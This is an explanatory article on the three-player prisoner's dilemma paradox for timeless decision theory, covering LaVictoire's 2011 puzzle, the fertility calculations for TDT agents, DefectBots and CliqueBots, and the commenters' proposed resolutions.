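# The three-player prisoner's dilemma paradox for timeless decision theory

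## The prisoner's dilemma and agents that read each other's code

The three-player prisoner's dilemma paradox is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its options. It concerns timeless decision theory (TDT), under which rational agents can cooperate where older theories have them betray one another. But in a three-player game where all players can read each other's source code, TDT agents support free riders, and their share of the population shrinks toward zero when they compete with agents that follow a much cruder rule.

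Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician, posed the puzzle on 27 August 2011 in a post titled "Decision Theory Paradox: PD with Three Implies Chaos?" on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. He wrote under the username orthonormal. The evidence that orthonormal is LaVictoire comes from Masquerade, an algorithm that resembles TDT. Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 index of original research on LessWrong credits Orthonormal with both the post and Masquerade. *Robust Cooperation* (2014), a history by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attributes Masquerade to LaVictoire, who mentioned in 2013 "the post I wrote about the Masquerade agent". Wei Dai, another LessWrong author, had raised a different three-agent puzzle for TDT in 2009.

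### Two players, one round

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation devised the prisoner's dilemma (PD) in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners in separate cells. Each player either cooperates or defects. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

In place of prisoners, orthonormal (2012), in *Decision Theories*, has two people who collaborate on a project but want different things from it. Either can get a little more of what they want at a large cost to the partner. These are the payoffs, X's first:

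| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
|---|---|---|
| **X cooperates** | 50, 50 | 10, 70 |
| **X defects** | 70, 10 | 30, 30 |

If Y cooperates, X gets 50 by cooperating and 70 by defecting. If Y defects, X gets 10 by cooperating and 30 by defecting. Defecting gains X 20 either way, so it dominates cooperating. Y faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 30 each, although they would get 50 each if both cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) labels the four payoffs temptation (here 70), reward (50), punishment (30) and sucker (10). Any symmetric game that ranks them in that order is a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the exact figures.

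With these figures, cooperating lowers the cooperator's payoff by 20 and raises the partner's by 40, whatever the partner does. Each player therefore chooses between helping themselves a little and helping someone else more. The game theorist Caspar Oesterheld introduces the dilemma in much the same way in AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), and LaVictoire's three-player game also has this form.

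The players meet only once. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play their game a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not defect every time. John Nash commented at the time that this left open what would be rational in a single round. In a repeated game, players can reward or punish earlier moves, which can give a selfish player an ordinary reason to cooperate that is absent from a one-shot PD.

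Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends defecting in the one-shot game. A CDT agent chooses the act with the best causal effects and treats the other players' choices as fixed. X's choice has no causal effect on Y's, so X compares the two rows column by column and defects. As *Decision Theories* points out, a CDT agent will defect even against a copy of itself, and even if it can prove that they will both make the same choice.

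### Choosing the output of an algorithm

Many people find that last result hard to accept. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that identical reasoners in a symmetric game will choose alike and should therefore cooperate. Any reasoning that leads X to an answer leads Y to the same answer, so the two cells of the table in which the players differ cannot occur, and the only possible outcomes are 50 each or 30 each. Hofstadter called this way of thinking superrationality.

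A defender of CDT can reply that X's cooperation may be excellent evidence that Y will cooperate, but does not cause Y to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a good decision aims at a good outcome rather than at evidence of one. Whatever Y chooses, X is 20 better off defecting. So the dispute is about what X controls when it chooses. If X controls only its own physical act, the causal argument is hard to fault.

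TDT gives a different answer to that question. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky states that an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it implements, including the output of every other instance of that computation. He illustrates the idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who knows exactly how both machines work, but hasn't done the multiplication, can see 56,088 on the Mars display and conclude that the Venus display shows the same number. No signal has passed between the planets. The displays agree because both depend on the result of the same multiplication.

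Yudkowsky's proposal is to put that answer into the agent's model of the world as if it were a cause. The model is a causal graph, a diagram of which facts depend on which, and it gets an extra node for the unknown output of a known computation. Both displays hang from the node. When the computation in question is the agent's own decision procedure, the agent evaluates an option by setting the node to that option and tracing everything downstream. In symbols, it picks the act A that maximises

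Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of the universe),

where the sum runs over outcomes O, U is the agent's utility, and the arrow □→ means "if this were so, that would follow". CDT uses a formula of the same shape. The difference is where the agent makes the hypothetical change: CDT alters one physical act, TDT alters the result of the computation wherever anything depends on it.

Suppose X and Y both run TDT and are alike in every way that bears on the choice. Setting the node to "cooperate" changes both acts and yields 50, while setting it to "defect" changes both and yields 30, so the agent cooperates out of pure self-interest. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) presents this as a formal version of superrationality and adds that it permits mutual cooperation "under certain circumstances". Cooperating is better only if the two choices depend on the same node,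 which is known as logical correlation. Critics have doubted that TDT is specified well enough to determine when choices are correlated in this way.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of TDT, began with Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). A UDT agent picks the best mapping from observations to acts, judging it without first updating on what it has observed. A TDT agent updates before choosing its output, so the two theories can disagree when what the agent has learned makes a previously attractive policy look bad.

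### What the source code changes

An agent that runs TDT still has to find out whom it is playing. The 2011 puzzle removes this problem by assuming that each player receives the others' source code before it chooses.

A CDT agent X gains nothing from reading the other player's code. At best, X learns which column of the table it is in, and it prefers to defect in both. In this setting, a CDT agent behaves exactly like DefectBot, a program that defects whatever it reads. A TDT agent can use the code because it can learn from it whether the other player's choice depends on its own. With two players, there are three cases to consider.

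A TDT agent that reads DefectBot's code finds an unconditional instruction to defect. DefectBot's move doesn't depend on how the TDT agent decides, so the TDT agent can only reach the outcomes in the right-hand column. It chooses between 10 and 30, and defects.

Against CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, the TDT agent is likewise limited to the left-hand column, where it gets 50 by cooperating or 70 by defecting. It defects. Some readers will find this unfair, because CooperateBot has done nothing to deserve it. LaVictoire defends the choice by comparing CooperateBot to a natural phenomenon. A rock that happens not to fall on a passer-by has "cooperated" in the sense of the game, but nobody owes the rock a concession. He makes one exception, for beings that can't predict anybody's behaviour but whose welfare the agent cares about. However, if the agent cares enough to prefer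 mutual cooperation to defecting against a cooperator, the payoffs are no longer those of a prisoner's dilemma.

When a TDT agent reads the code of another TDT agent, it sees that its opponent uses the same decision procedure, so both must make the same choice. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 50 and mutual defection gives each 30, so both cooperate. For the same reason, a TDT agent cooperates with an opponent that isn't a TDT agent but cooperates exactly when it reads that the TDT agent will. The TDT agent cooperates in both cases because the two choices are dependent, and running the same code is just the simplest way to make them so.

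So a TDT agent never receives the sucker's payoff of 10 against these opponents, because it gives up 20 only when doing so gains it 40.

### The expectation that rational agents win

Yudkowsky meant TDT to meet a standard as well as to handle particular puzzles. In his 2009 post, he concludes that "rational agents win" and criticizes philosophers who decide what is reasonable by intuition when they could first check which agents end up with the money.

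The test case is Newcomb's problem. Omega, an all-powerful and truthful experimenter whose predictions are extremely good, offers an agent two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A CDT agent reasons that the contents are already settled, so it takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. A TDT agent treats Omega's prediction and its own act as two results of the same computation, so it takes only the opaque box and leaves with $1,000,000.

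Defenders of CDT say that Omega has chosen to reward irrationality, and that a decision theory should not be changed to win such rewards. The complaint has some force, since one could invent a contest that pays anyone whose source code begins with the letter Q. Yudkowsky responds by claiming only that TDT should win on problems where the payoff depends on the type of decision an agent makes and not on the algorithm that produced it. Newcomb's problem meets this condition because Omega pays anyone it predicts will take one box, for whatever reason, but the letter Q contest does not, because its payoff depends on the code itself. In the debate over the three-player game, a "fair" problem is roughly one that meets this condition.

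Most academic philosophers have not accepted Yudkowsky's standard. Wolfgang Schwarz, in a critical discussion of later work by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that decision theorists commonly allow for situations where it would be better to be irrational. On that view, a theory can be correct even if its followers end up poor, so losing a tournament would be no objection to TDT. The paradox is a problem for people who share Yudkowsky's standard, as LaVictoire did.

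LaVictoire's way of measuring who wins comes from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who invited people to submit programs for a repeated PD and played them against each other. Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, brought the results to a wide audience. The most successful program was a very simple one called tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies its partner's last move. Axelrod also ran an evolutionary version in which successful programs multiply and unsuccessful ones die out. A one-shot game has no earlier moves to copy, so a program has to base its choice on its partner's source code instead of its partner's record.

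It does this well when agents meet in pairs. The table shows the payoff to the agent named on the left, based on the three cases above and the fixed behaviour of the two bots.

| | against TDT | against DefectBot | against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TDT** | 50 | 30 | 70 |
| **DefectBot** | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| **CooperateBot** | 10 | 10 | 50 |

If agents meet at random and leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs, TDT agents take over from any starting share above zero. TDT agents and DefectBots do equally well against CooperateBots and against DefectBots, but against a TDT agent, another TDT agent gets 50 and a DefectBot gets 30. If p is the share of TDT agents in the population, they therefore average 20p more than DefectBots. When all the other agents are DefectBots, TDT agents average 32 to the DefectBots' 30 if they make up a tenth of the population, and 40 to 30 if they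 make up half. CooperateBots do worse than both other types in any mixture.

CliqueBot is an opponent that cooperates only with other CliqueBots. The idea is older than TDT. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) traces a well-known version to the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz, who showed in 2004 that two players who both submit such a program are in equilibrium. CliqueBots and TDT agents score the same against DefectBot, CooperateBot and their own kind. When a CliqueBot meets a TDT agent, it defects because their code differs. The TDT agent predicts this and defects too, so both get 30. In a population of just these two types, each gets 50 from its own kind and 30 from the other, so whichever starts in the majority drives the other out.

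LaVictoire allowed for such standoffs in a footnote. He claimed that in the two-player case TDT beats or ties any other decision theory, where a tie can mean a war that either side is equally likely to win. It is also debatable whether a CliqueBot is a fair opponent by Yudkowsky's test, because it responds to which program the other player is and ignores what that program would do. DefectBot avoids this problem because it treats every player alike. Anyone who accepted the two-player result had good reason to expect that TDT agents would also drive out DefectBots when Omega picked three players at a time.

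## The three-player game and how its population evolves

LaVictoire sets his game in a simulated world with a population of agents. Omega draws three of them at random, wipes their memories, shows each the source code of the other two, and asks each in private whether it cooperates or defects. An agent that defects gets 2 children, while an agent that cooperates gets none for itself but gives 3 to each of the other two players.

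This is a three-player prisoner's dilemma. A player has 2 more children if it defects, whatever the others do. But each player has 6 children if all three cooperate and only 2 if all three defect.

Omega returns the players' children to the population, but not the players. Each child is a near-copy of its parent and has the same decision theory. Even when everyone defects, three agents leave the population and six children enter it, so the population keeps growing and the types compete over their shares of it.

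LaVictoire also removed the ordinary reasons for cooperating. Because of the memory wipe, nobody can reward or punish earlier behaviour. Each agent cares only about how many children it has, not about its other relatives or agents that share its decision theory. Agents with longer-sighted goals would choose differently. The only remaining reason to cooperate is that another player's choice may depend on one's own.

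### What TDT agents choose

LaVictoire left the results as four exercises and posted solutions nine days later, on 5 September 2011. The first exercise is to work out what a TDT agent does when the population contains only TDT agents and DefectBots. The solution assumes that all the TDT agents in a game make the same choice.

A TDT agent cooperates exactly when at least one of the other two players is also a TDT agent. If it meets two DefectBots, it gets 0 children by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so it defects. If only one of the others is a TDT agent, the two TDT agents make the same choice, and each gets 3 children if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. Three TDT agents also make the same choice, and each gets 6 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. LaVictoire later conceded to a commenter, Douglas Knight, that the full calculation is less simple, because an agent's policy also affects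 whom it is likely to meet.

The trouble comes from games with two TDT agents and one DefectBot. The TDT agents get 3 children each. The DefectBot gets 2 for defecting and 3 from each TDT agent, for a total of 8. That is more than a TDT agent can get in any game with these types of players, even one with two other TDT agents.

The TDT agents can predict this, since they have read the DefectBot's code. But a cooperator can't choose who benefits, so neither TDT agent can help the other without helping the DefectBot too. If both defected, the DefectBot would have 2 children instead of 8, but each TDT agent would have one fewer child. An agent that cares only about its own children has no reason to accept that loss.

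This cannot happen in a two-player game, where the only player who gains from a TDT agent's cooperation is the one whose cooperation depends on it. A third player can benefit from that cooperation even if its own choice does not depend on anyone else's.

### How free riders come to make up half the population

How the population changes depends on each type's fertility, the expected number of children an agent of that type gets from one game. Let y be the share of TDT agents in a large population. A DefectBot always gets 2 children, and it gets 6 more if both other players are TDT agents, which happens with probability y². Its fertility is therefore 2 + 6y².

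A TDT agent gets 2 children if neither of the others is a TDT agent, 3 if one is, and 6 if both are. So it gets 1 child more than the minimum of 2 with probability 2y(1 − y), and 4 more with probability y². Its fertility is 2 + 2y(1 − y) + 4y², which simplifies to 2 + 2y + 2y².

TDT agents are ahead by 2y − 4y², which is positive when y is below one half and negative when it is above. These are the figures for a few mixtures:

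| Share of TDT agents | Fertility of TDT agents | Fertility of DefectBots |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.22 | 2.06 |
| 50% | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 90% | 5.42 | 6.86 |
| nearly 100% | 6.00 | 8.00 |

When TDT agents are scarce, a DefectBot rarely meets two of them in the same game, while a TDT agent gains from meeting even one other TDT agent. A DefectBot usually meets two once TDT agents are common. The population moves towards an even split from either side and stays there, so TDT only ties with DefectBot.

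The post's title, "PD with Three Implies Chaos?", puns on Li and Yorke's 1975 paper "Period Three Implies Chaos". As Weisstein explains in *Period Three Theorem*, Li and Yorke proved that a one-dimensional system with a regular cycle of period three also has cycles of every other length, as well as completely chaotic ones. The shares in LaVictoire's game settle down, so the game is not chaotic in that sense.

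At the even split, everyone has 3.5 children on average, compared with 6 in a population made up entirely of TDT agents. LaVictoire puts the TDT agents' rate of reproduction at less than 30% of what it would be if they were alone, a figure that comes from counting births to all the TDT agents in a game together. In an evenly split population, a game includes zero, one, two or three TDT agents with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The TDT agents in these games have 0, 2, 6 and 18 children between them, an average of 5.25, which is about 29% of the 18 they would have in a population of only TDT agents. The DefectBots have 6, 4, 8 and 0, also an average of 5.25.

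In an all-TDT population the average would be 18, and 5.25 is about 29% of that. Part of the fall reflects the smaller number of TDT agents, since a game at the even split has an average of 1.5 of them instead of three. An individual TDT agent still has 58% as many children as it would in an all-TDT population, so the 30% figure overstates the harm DefectBots do to each TDT agent.

### When defecting pays almost as well

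LaVictoire then changed the payoffs so that a defector gets 200 children and a cooperator gives 201 to each of the other players. He reported that DefectBots would end up outnumbering TDT agents by 100 to 1. His solutions don't include a general formula, but the method above yields one.

Suppose defecting gives the defector d children and cooperating gives b to each other player, with d below b. Two TDT agents who meet a DefectBot still cooperate, because b is more than d. A DefectBot's fertility is now

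d + 2by²,

and a TDT agent's is

d(1 − y)² + 2by.

Setting the two equal gives y = 2(b − d)/(2b − d), so the ratio of DefectBots to TDT agents is d to 2(b − d). With d = 2 and b = 3, the ratio is 2 to 2, the even split found above. With d = 200 and b = 201, it is 200 to 2, or 100 to 1, as LaVictoire said.

In that second game, two TDT agents who meet a DefectBot cooperate in order to have 201 children each instead of 200. Their cooperation also gives the DefectBot 402 children on top of its own 200. The TDT agents become so rare that everyone in the final population averages barely more than 200 children, about half of the 402 that each would have if all were TDT agents.

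By the same formula, a bigger benefit from cooperation shrinks DefectBots' share of the population but never eliminates it. If a cooperator gave each of the other players 20 children and a defector still got 2, there would be one DefectBot for every 18 TDT agents.

TDT agents do better if the payoff for defecting rises slightly. Suppose a defector gets 202 children and a cooperator still gives each other player 201. Two TDT agents who meet a DefectBot now compare 201 with 202, and defect. Three TDT agents compare 402 with 202, and cooperate. DefectBots never receive anything from other players, so they get 202 in every game, while TDT agents average 202 + 200y², where y is their share of the population, and take over. So DefectBots can free-ride only if cooperation is worthwhile for two TDT agents on their own. If it takes three to make cooperation worthwhile, TDT agents give DefectBots nothing,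 even without intending to exclude them.

### The CliqueBot takeover

For LaVictoire, a tie with DefectBot was not the worst of it. He next added CliqueBots, which cooperate only if both of the other players are CliqueBots. To a TDT agent, a CliqueBot is as unresponsive as a DefectBot, because it will defect in any game that includes a TDT agent. These are the numbers of children each type gets, depending on the company it keeps:

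| The other two players | TDT agent | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| two TDT agents | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| one TDT agent and one bot of either type | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| two CliqueBots | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| any other pair of bots | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A CliqueBot has 8 children when it free-rides on two TDT agents and 6 when it plays with two other CliqueBots. A free rider can't exploit a pair of CliqueBots, because both defect when the third player is an outsider.

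Let x be the share of DefectBots, y the share of TDT agents and z the share of CliqueBots. The fertilities are:

- DefectBots: 2 + 6y²
- TDT agents: 2 + 2y + 2y²
- CliqueBots: 2 + 6y² + 4z²

CliqueBots average 4z² more children than DefectBots in every mixture. They also average more than TDT agents in every mixture of just those two types. A few CliqueBots among many TDT agents average close to 8 children, compared with 6 for the TDT agents. If the two types are equally common, CliqueBots average 4.5 and TDT agents 3.5. If TDT agents are rare, CliqueBots average close to 6 and TDT agents close to 2. CliqueBots therefore drive out TDT agents even when they start as a small minority, whereas in the two-player game whichever of these two types started in the majority drove out the other.

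With all three types present, TDT agents can do better than CliqueBots for a while. By the two formulas, this happens only where y² + z² is less than y/2. For example, if DefectBots make up 80% of the population and the other types 10% each, TDT agents average 2.22 children, CliqueBots 2.10 and DefectBots 2.06. TDT agents do better here because meetings of three of a kind are rare when most players are outsiders, and two TDT agents, unlike two CliqueBots, benefit from meeting each other even when the third player is of another type.

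LaVictoire calls this region tiny and says that the population drifts out of it and doesn't return. The region covers about a fifth of all possible mixtures, so it isn't that small, but he is right about the drift. Inside the region, TDT agents have the highest fertility, so their share rises. The CliqueBots can't dwindle away in the meantime, because they always gain on the DefectBots. The population therefore reaches the edge of the region, where TDT agents and CliqueBots are equally fertile and both are gaining on the DefectBots. Both shares grow there by the same factor k, so y² + z² grows by a factor of k², while y/2 grows only by a factor of k. That carries the population out, and since the same thing happens at every point of the edge, it can't come back in.

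Outside the region, CliqueBots have the highest fertility, and their share rises until the others' shares approach zero. This can take an extremely long time. In a population of 50% TDT agents, 49% DefectBots and 1% CliqueBots, the first two types average 3.5 children and the CliqueBots average 3.5004. Their lead grows with the square of their share, so the takeover is very slow at first and rapid later. Once it is complete, CliqueBots average 6 children, the same as TDT agents would have had in a population of only TDT agents.

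### From average births to a random population

These calculations use average births, but Omega draws its players at random. LaVictoire claims that the shares still reach their limits with probability 1. His solutions treat a very large population as if its shares changed smoothly, according to a differential equation. He admitted that this was not a rigorous proof but defended it as the correct heuristic calculation.

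There is good mathematical support for the shortcut. *Generalized Urn Models of Evolutionary Processes* (Benaïm, Schreiber and Tarrès, 2004) studies random populations in which each encounter adds or removes a limited number of individuals, with probabilities that depend on the types' shares. It builds on an earlier theorem of Schreiber's that such a population follows the matching differential equation more and more closely as it grows. Omega's game fits the conditions. Each round removes three agents and adds at most 18, and the population always grows by at least three. Drawing players without replacement changes the probabilities only by an amount that shrinks as the population grows.

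That isn't quite enough to establish probability 1. One must also rule out the population getting stuck by chance at a mixture that the equation would push it away from. Benaïm and colleagues prove that this almost never happens at unstable resting points they call nondegenerate. But in LaVictoire's game some of the pushes are very weak. For instance, the CliqueBots' advantage over DefectBots shrinks to zero as the CliqueBots' share does. His claim is plausible, but it probably needs a separate argument for resting points where the push is this weak.

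### Rival cliques

A commenter on the post pointed out that no program, including a CliqueBot, wins in every population. Suppose two programs, CliqueBotA and CliqueBotB, each cooperate with copies of themselves and defect otherwise. A population made up entirely of either one is stable. Any newcomer among CliqueBotAs, however clever, nearly always meets two of them, and they defect because of its presence, so it gets at most 2 children while they average close to 6. A program would have to be a CliqueBotA to win among CliqueBotAs, and it would then lose among CliqueBotBs.

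LaVictoire replied by pointing to his footnote about evenly matched wars, and the three-player payoffs do produce such a war. If CliqueBotAs make up 60% of a population and CliqueBotBs the rest, the As average 3.44 children and the Bs 2.64, so the As win. The Bs win if the shares are reversed. The larger clique also does better when TDT agents and DefectBots are present, because each clique's advantage over the DefectBots is four times the square of its own share. The most numerous clique eventually takes over, so the CliqueBot strategy succeeds only for agents in that clique.

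This matters because several cliques can easily form by accident. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which LaVictoire co-wrote, defines CliqueBot as a program that cooperates only with exact copies of its own code. Two CliqueBots that encode programs as numbers in different ways would defect against each other, and the paper compares a world of such agents to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) likewise objects that if someone from another community writes a slightly different version of CliqueBot, the two versions defect on each other.

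In LaVictoire's 2011 game, Omega's children are only near-copies of their parents, so a CliqueBot that required exactly matching code would defect against its own siblings. The game avoids this problem by assuming that CliqueBots can recognise one another despite small differences, and their takeover depends on this assumption.

Barasz and colleagues give a short proof, for two players, that no program does best against every opponent. For any program X, one can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program, so X does worse against that opponent than another program would. More generally, an opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program's code. The commenter who proposed the two cliques described a stranger program, which finds the largest integer in its opponent's code and is more likely to cooperate the larger that integer is. No program is a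 best reply to a group of such programs, because one can always write in a larger integer.

CliqueBots also lose out by defecting against agents that would be worth helping. In a follow-up post, *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* (2011), LaVictoire credits a commenter called Jack with an example of how this puts them at a disadvantage to TDT agents in a more mixed population. Two TDT agents who meet a CooperateBot, for instance, cooperate because that gets them 6 children each instead of 5, whereas two CliqueBots defect and get 5 each. But a CooperateBot always has exactly 2 fewer children than a DefectBot would have in its place, so CooperateBots die out and the TDT agents lose this advantage.

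## Whether the agents lose by their own standard

LaVictoire ended his puzzle by asking why TDT agents lose a game that looks perfectly fair to them. Several readers answered that the agents don't lose. He had stipulated that each agent cares only about how many children it has, and in every game a TDT agent picks the option that gives it more children. When one reader objected that TDT agents would have far more children in the long run if they all turned into CliqueBots, another replied that they would also make more paperclips if they all turned into paperclip maximisers.

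LaVictoire confirmed that this was his intended solution. In *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, posted six days after the puzzle, he admitted to a "sleight of hand". He had judged TDT by which type fills the population after many rounds, but had given the agents a goal that included only their immediate children.

### One child against six

The conflict between the two goals arises when Omega draws two TDT agents and a DefectBot. These are the results if the TDT agents cooperate and if they refuse:

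| | They cooperate | They refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Children of each TDT agent | 3 | 2 |
| Children of the DefectBot | 8 | 2 |
| TDT agents' share of all the children | 6 of 14 | 4 of 6 |

If the TDT agents refuse to cooperate, each has one fewer child and the DefectBot has six fewer. An agent that cares about its great-grandchildren can't look only at the top row, because its descendants will have to play with the DefectBot's descendants.

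A single refusal would leave even an agent that cares about later generations worse off. The agent gives up a child, and in a large population, six fewer DefectBots make almost no difference to anyone's descendants. Refusing is beneficial only if all TDT agents refuse, but under TDT an agent should compare the outcome if all of them refuse with the outcome if none do.

### What long-sighted agents achieve

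Suppose TDT agents care about distant descendants and therefore cooperate only when all three players are TDT agents. If y is their share of the population, their fertility falls from 2 + 2y + 2y² to 2 + 4y². DefectBots now never receive anything and always have 2 children. TDT agents have more children than DefectBots in every mixture, so they take over from any starting share above zero.

This hurts them at first. The table shows the average number of living descendants of one original TDT agent in an evenly split population where everyone in a generation plays once before their children do.

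| Generation | TDT agents cooperate beside DefectBots | TDT agents refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 12.3 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 42.9 | 42.1 |
| 4 | 150 | 203 |
| 5 | 525 | 1,104 |

If the agent refuses, it has fewer descendants for three generations but about twice as many by the fifth. By then TDT agents make up 97% of the population, and their fertility is close to 6.

CliqueBots are a harder opponent. They took over the original game by free-riding on pairs of TDT agents, which long-sighted agents no longer allow. If z is the CliqueBots' share, their fertility is now 2 + 4z², against 2 + 4y² for the TDT agents, so the larger group wins. LaVictoire says that long-sighted TDT agents get "at least a fair fight" and that the paradox vanishes. A small group of TDT agents still loses to a large group of CliqueBots, but he had already accepted contests that either side wins if it starts larger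 as ties in the two-player game. The third player therefore no longer makes TDT's position worse.

TDT agents can do better than compete on equal terms if the population includes CooperateBots. A TDT agent can still cooperate when its partners are another TDT agent and a CooperateBot, which preserves the advantage over CliqueBots that the commenter Jack pointed out. Cooperating gains each TDT agent one child and the CooperateBot six. The ratio is the same as with a DefectBot, but the extra CooperateBots will give children to the TDT agents' descendants, whereas extra DefectBots would exploit them.

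If TDT agents, CliqueBots and CooperateBots each start with a third of the population, TDT agents average 4.67 children, CliqueBots 4.44 and CooperateBots 2.67. The CooperateBots still die out, but by then TDT agents outnumber CliqueBots, and the larger group wins.

LaVictoire qualified this solution. If the agents suspect that Omega will soon end the game, they may not have time to benefit from refusing, which takes four generations in the example above. Refusing may also not benefit agents that heavily discount the future. With the same starting population, cooperating beside DefectBots remains the better policy for an agent that values a grandchild at less than roughly an eighth of a child, a great-grandchild at less than an eighth of that, and so on.

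Some limit on the future is necessary, though, because if the games go on forever, every policy leads to infinitely many descendants and the agent has nothing to maximise. LaVictoire's solutions therefore assume that Omega stops after a fixed number of games or once the population reaches a certain size.

His other limit is that Omega must pay the players in children. If it paid in utility instead, a DefectBot's 8 units would not produce more DefectBots, so two TDT agents would have no reason to refuse, however far ahead they looked.

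### More descendants or a larger share

A commenter on LaVictoire's solutions argued that the agents' goal is short-sighted and also doesn't match the puzzle's measure of success. The puzzle counts TDT agents as losers when their share of the population shrinks, but no agent in it is trying to maximise a share. If one policy gives TDT agents X descendants and a majority, and another gives them X + 1 descendants and a minority, an agent that wants descendants should prefer the second, but it is a defeat by the puzzle's measure. Another reader made the related complaint that a contest for shares is zero-sum, unlike a prisoner's dilemma.

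The commenter proposed that the agents should maximise their type's share of the next generation, and said that either repair is enough in LaVictoire's game because agents that want distant descendants choose the same acts as agents that want a larger share. This is nearly right. When TDT agents cooperate in a game with a DefectBot, they add two TDT agents and six DefectBots to the next generation. This raises the TDT agents' share if they make up less than a quarter of the population and lowers it if they make up more. With TDT agents at 10%, their lead over DefectBots is 0.16 children if they cooperate in such games and 0.04 if they refuse.

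Refusing from the beginning is therefore not the best policy for either goal. TDT agents should help one another while they are rare, even if this also helps DefectBots, and shut DefectBots out once TDT agents are common. To do this, they need to know roughly how common they are, which they don't need to know to maximise their immediate children.

The commenter also held that simple variants of the game would require both repairs. A final round is enough to show that caring about all one's descendants doesn't guarantee a larger share. Suppose TDT agents make up half the population and Omega announces that everyone will play exactly once more. Agents that want many descendants will cooperate alongside DefectBots, because 3 children are better than 2, while agents that want a larger share will refuse. Foresight doesn't remove this difference, because there are no later rounds to consider.

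The commenter argued that an agent will look foolish whenever others judge it by a standard other than its own goal. This is a good defence of TDT as a decision theory, because a decision theory is supposed to serve whatever goal an agent has. But it assumes that TDT agents do maximise the number of their immediate children, which Douglas Knight questioned.

### Games played one after another

LaVictoire's solution to Exercise 1, which asks when a TDT agent cooperates, considers each game separately. Knight pointed out that considering each game separately is enough only if Omega divides the whole population into threes, runs all the games, and then starts again with the children. Each agent then plays only with members of its own generation, and the TDT agents' policy can't affect who plays whom.

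In the post, however, Omega draws three agents, replaces them with their children, and draws again, so an agent that is still waiting may later play with the children of agents that have already played. The TDT agents in those earlier games ran the same algorithm as the waiting agent. When two TDT agents play with one DefectBot, the DefectBot has eight children if the algorithm cooperates and two if it defects. The policy therefore affects how many DefectBots an agent is likely to meet, and so how many children it will have.

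To find the best policy, an agent has to know how the population will develop under each one. The later exercises cover this, but their solutions assume the answer to Exercise 1, so Exercise 1 can't be solved first.

Knight illustrated the effect with a single DefectBot in a population of TDT agents. Suppose the DefectBot and each of its children meet two of the original TDT agents. There are three such meetings if TDT agents refuse and nine if they cooperate. A TDT agent in one of these meetings has 2 children if it refuses and 3 if it cooperates, compared with 6 if it meets two other TDT agents. In total, the original agents have 24 fewer children than they would without the DefectBot if they refuse, and 54 fewer if they cooperate. Knight called the assumption about who meets whom unreasonable, since many of the DefectBot's children would meet agents born later, but the example shows how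 cooperating can leave an agent with fewer children of its own.

He added that the answer depends on the agents' utility function, or how much they value each additional child, and not just on whether they prefer more children to fewer. To show this, he changed the payoffs so that a defector always gets one child, while cooperation in the Nth game is worth N children. If everyone cooperates, the population grows so fast that some agents never play and have no children. If everyone defects, the population stays the same size, and every agent eventually plays and has one child. Sufficiently cautious agents would prefer the certain child, so they would defect even if the whole population used TDT.

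Knight guessed that, with LaVictoire's own payoffs, agents with linear utility, which value every child equally, would probably still cooperate beside a DefectBot. A rough calculation suggests that refusing is better for most starting populations. The calculation assumes a large population and, as LaVictoire did, treats its shares as changing smoothly. If the population starts evenly split and TDT agents cooperate beside DefectBots, the split stays even, and an original TDT agent can expect 3.5 children whenever Omega draws it. If TDT agents refuse, it can expect only 3 children if drawn at once, but more if drawn later, because the DefectBots' share falls. Averaged over all the times at which Omega might draw it, the expected number is about 4.4. Cooperating becomes better on this measure when TDT agents start with less than about 30% of the population.

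So even agents that care only about their immediate children can have a reason to refuse to cooperate, but only when they consider the policy in advance. An agent already matched with a DefectBot will never play again, so the population's future can't affect how many children it has. If its other partner is a TDT agent, it does better by cooperating.

LaVictoire saw that the problem had the same structure as Parfit's Hitchhiker. In that puzzle, a driver will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay once they reach town, but by then the traveller gains nothing by paying. TDT is supposed to recommend paying, so LaVictoire concluded that TDT agents should also refuse to support DefectBots. He was not sure of this, because TDT does badly in another puzzle, the Counterfactual Mugging. There, Omega asks for money after a coin toss. If the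 coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid out a larger sum, but only to someone who would hand over the money when asked. If agents in the first round don't refuse, it is unclear why agents in later rounds would. LaVictoire nevertheless wrote "Drat, and thanks" and conceded Knight's main point.

This concession weakens the defence that TDT agents don't lose by their own standard. In an evenly split population they average 3.5 immediate children, and they would average close to 6 if earlier TDT agents had refused for long enough. If TDT still recommends cooperating because it updates on who the other players are, its agents have fewer children than they could have had, which is a loss by the standard LaVictoire gave them. UDT, which doesn't update in this way, would avoid that loss.

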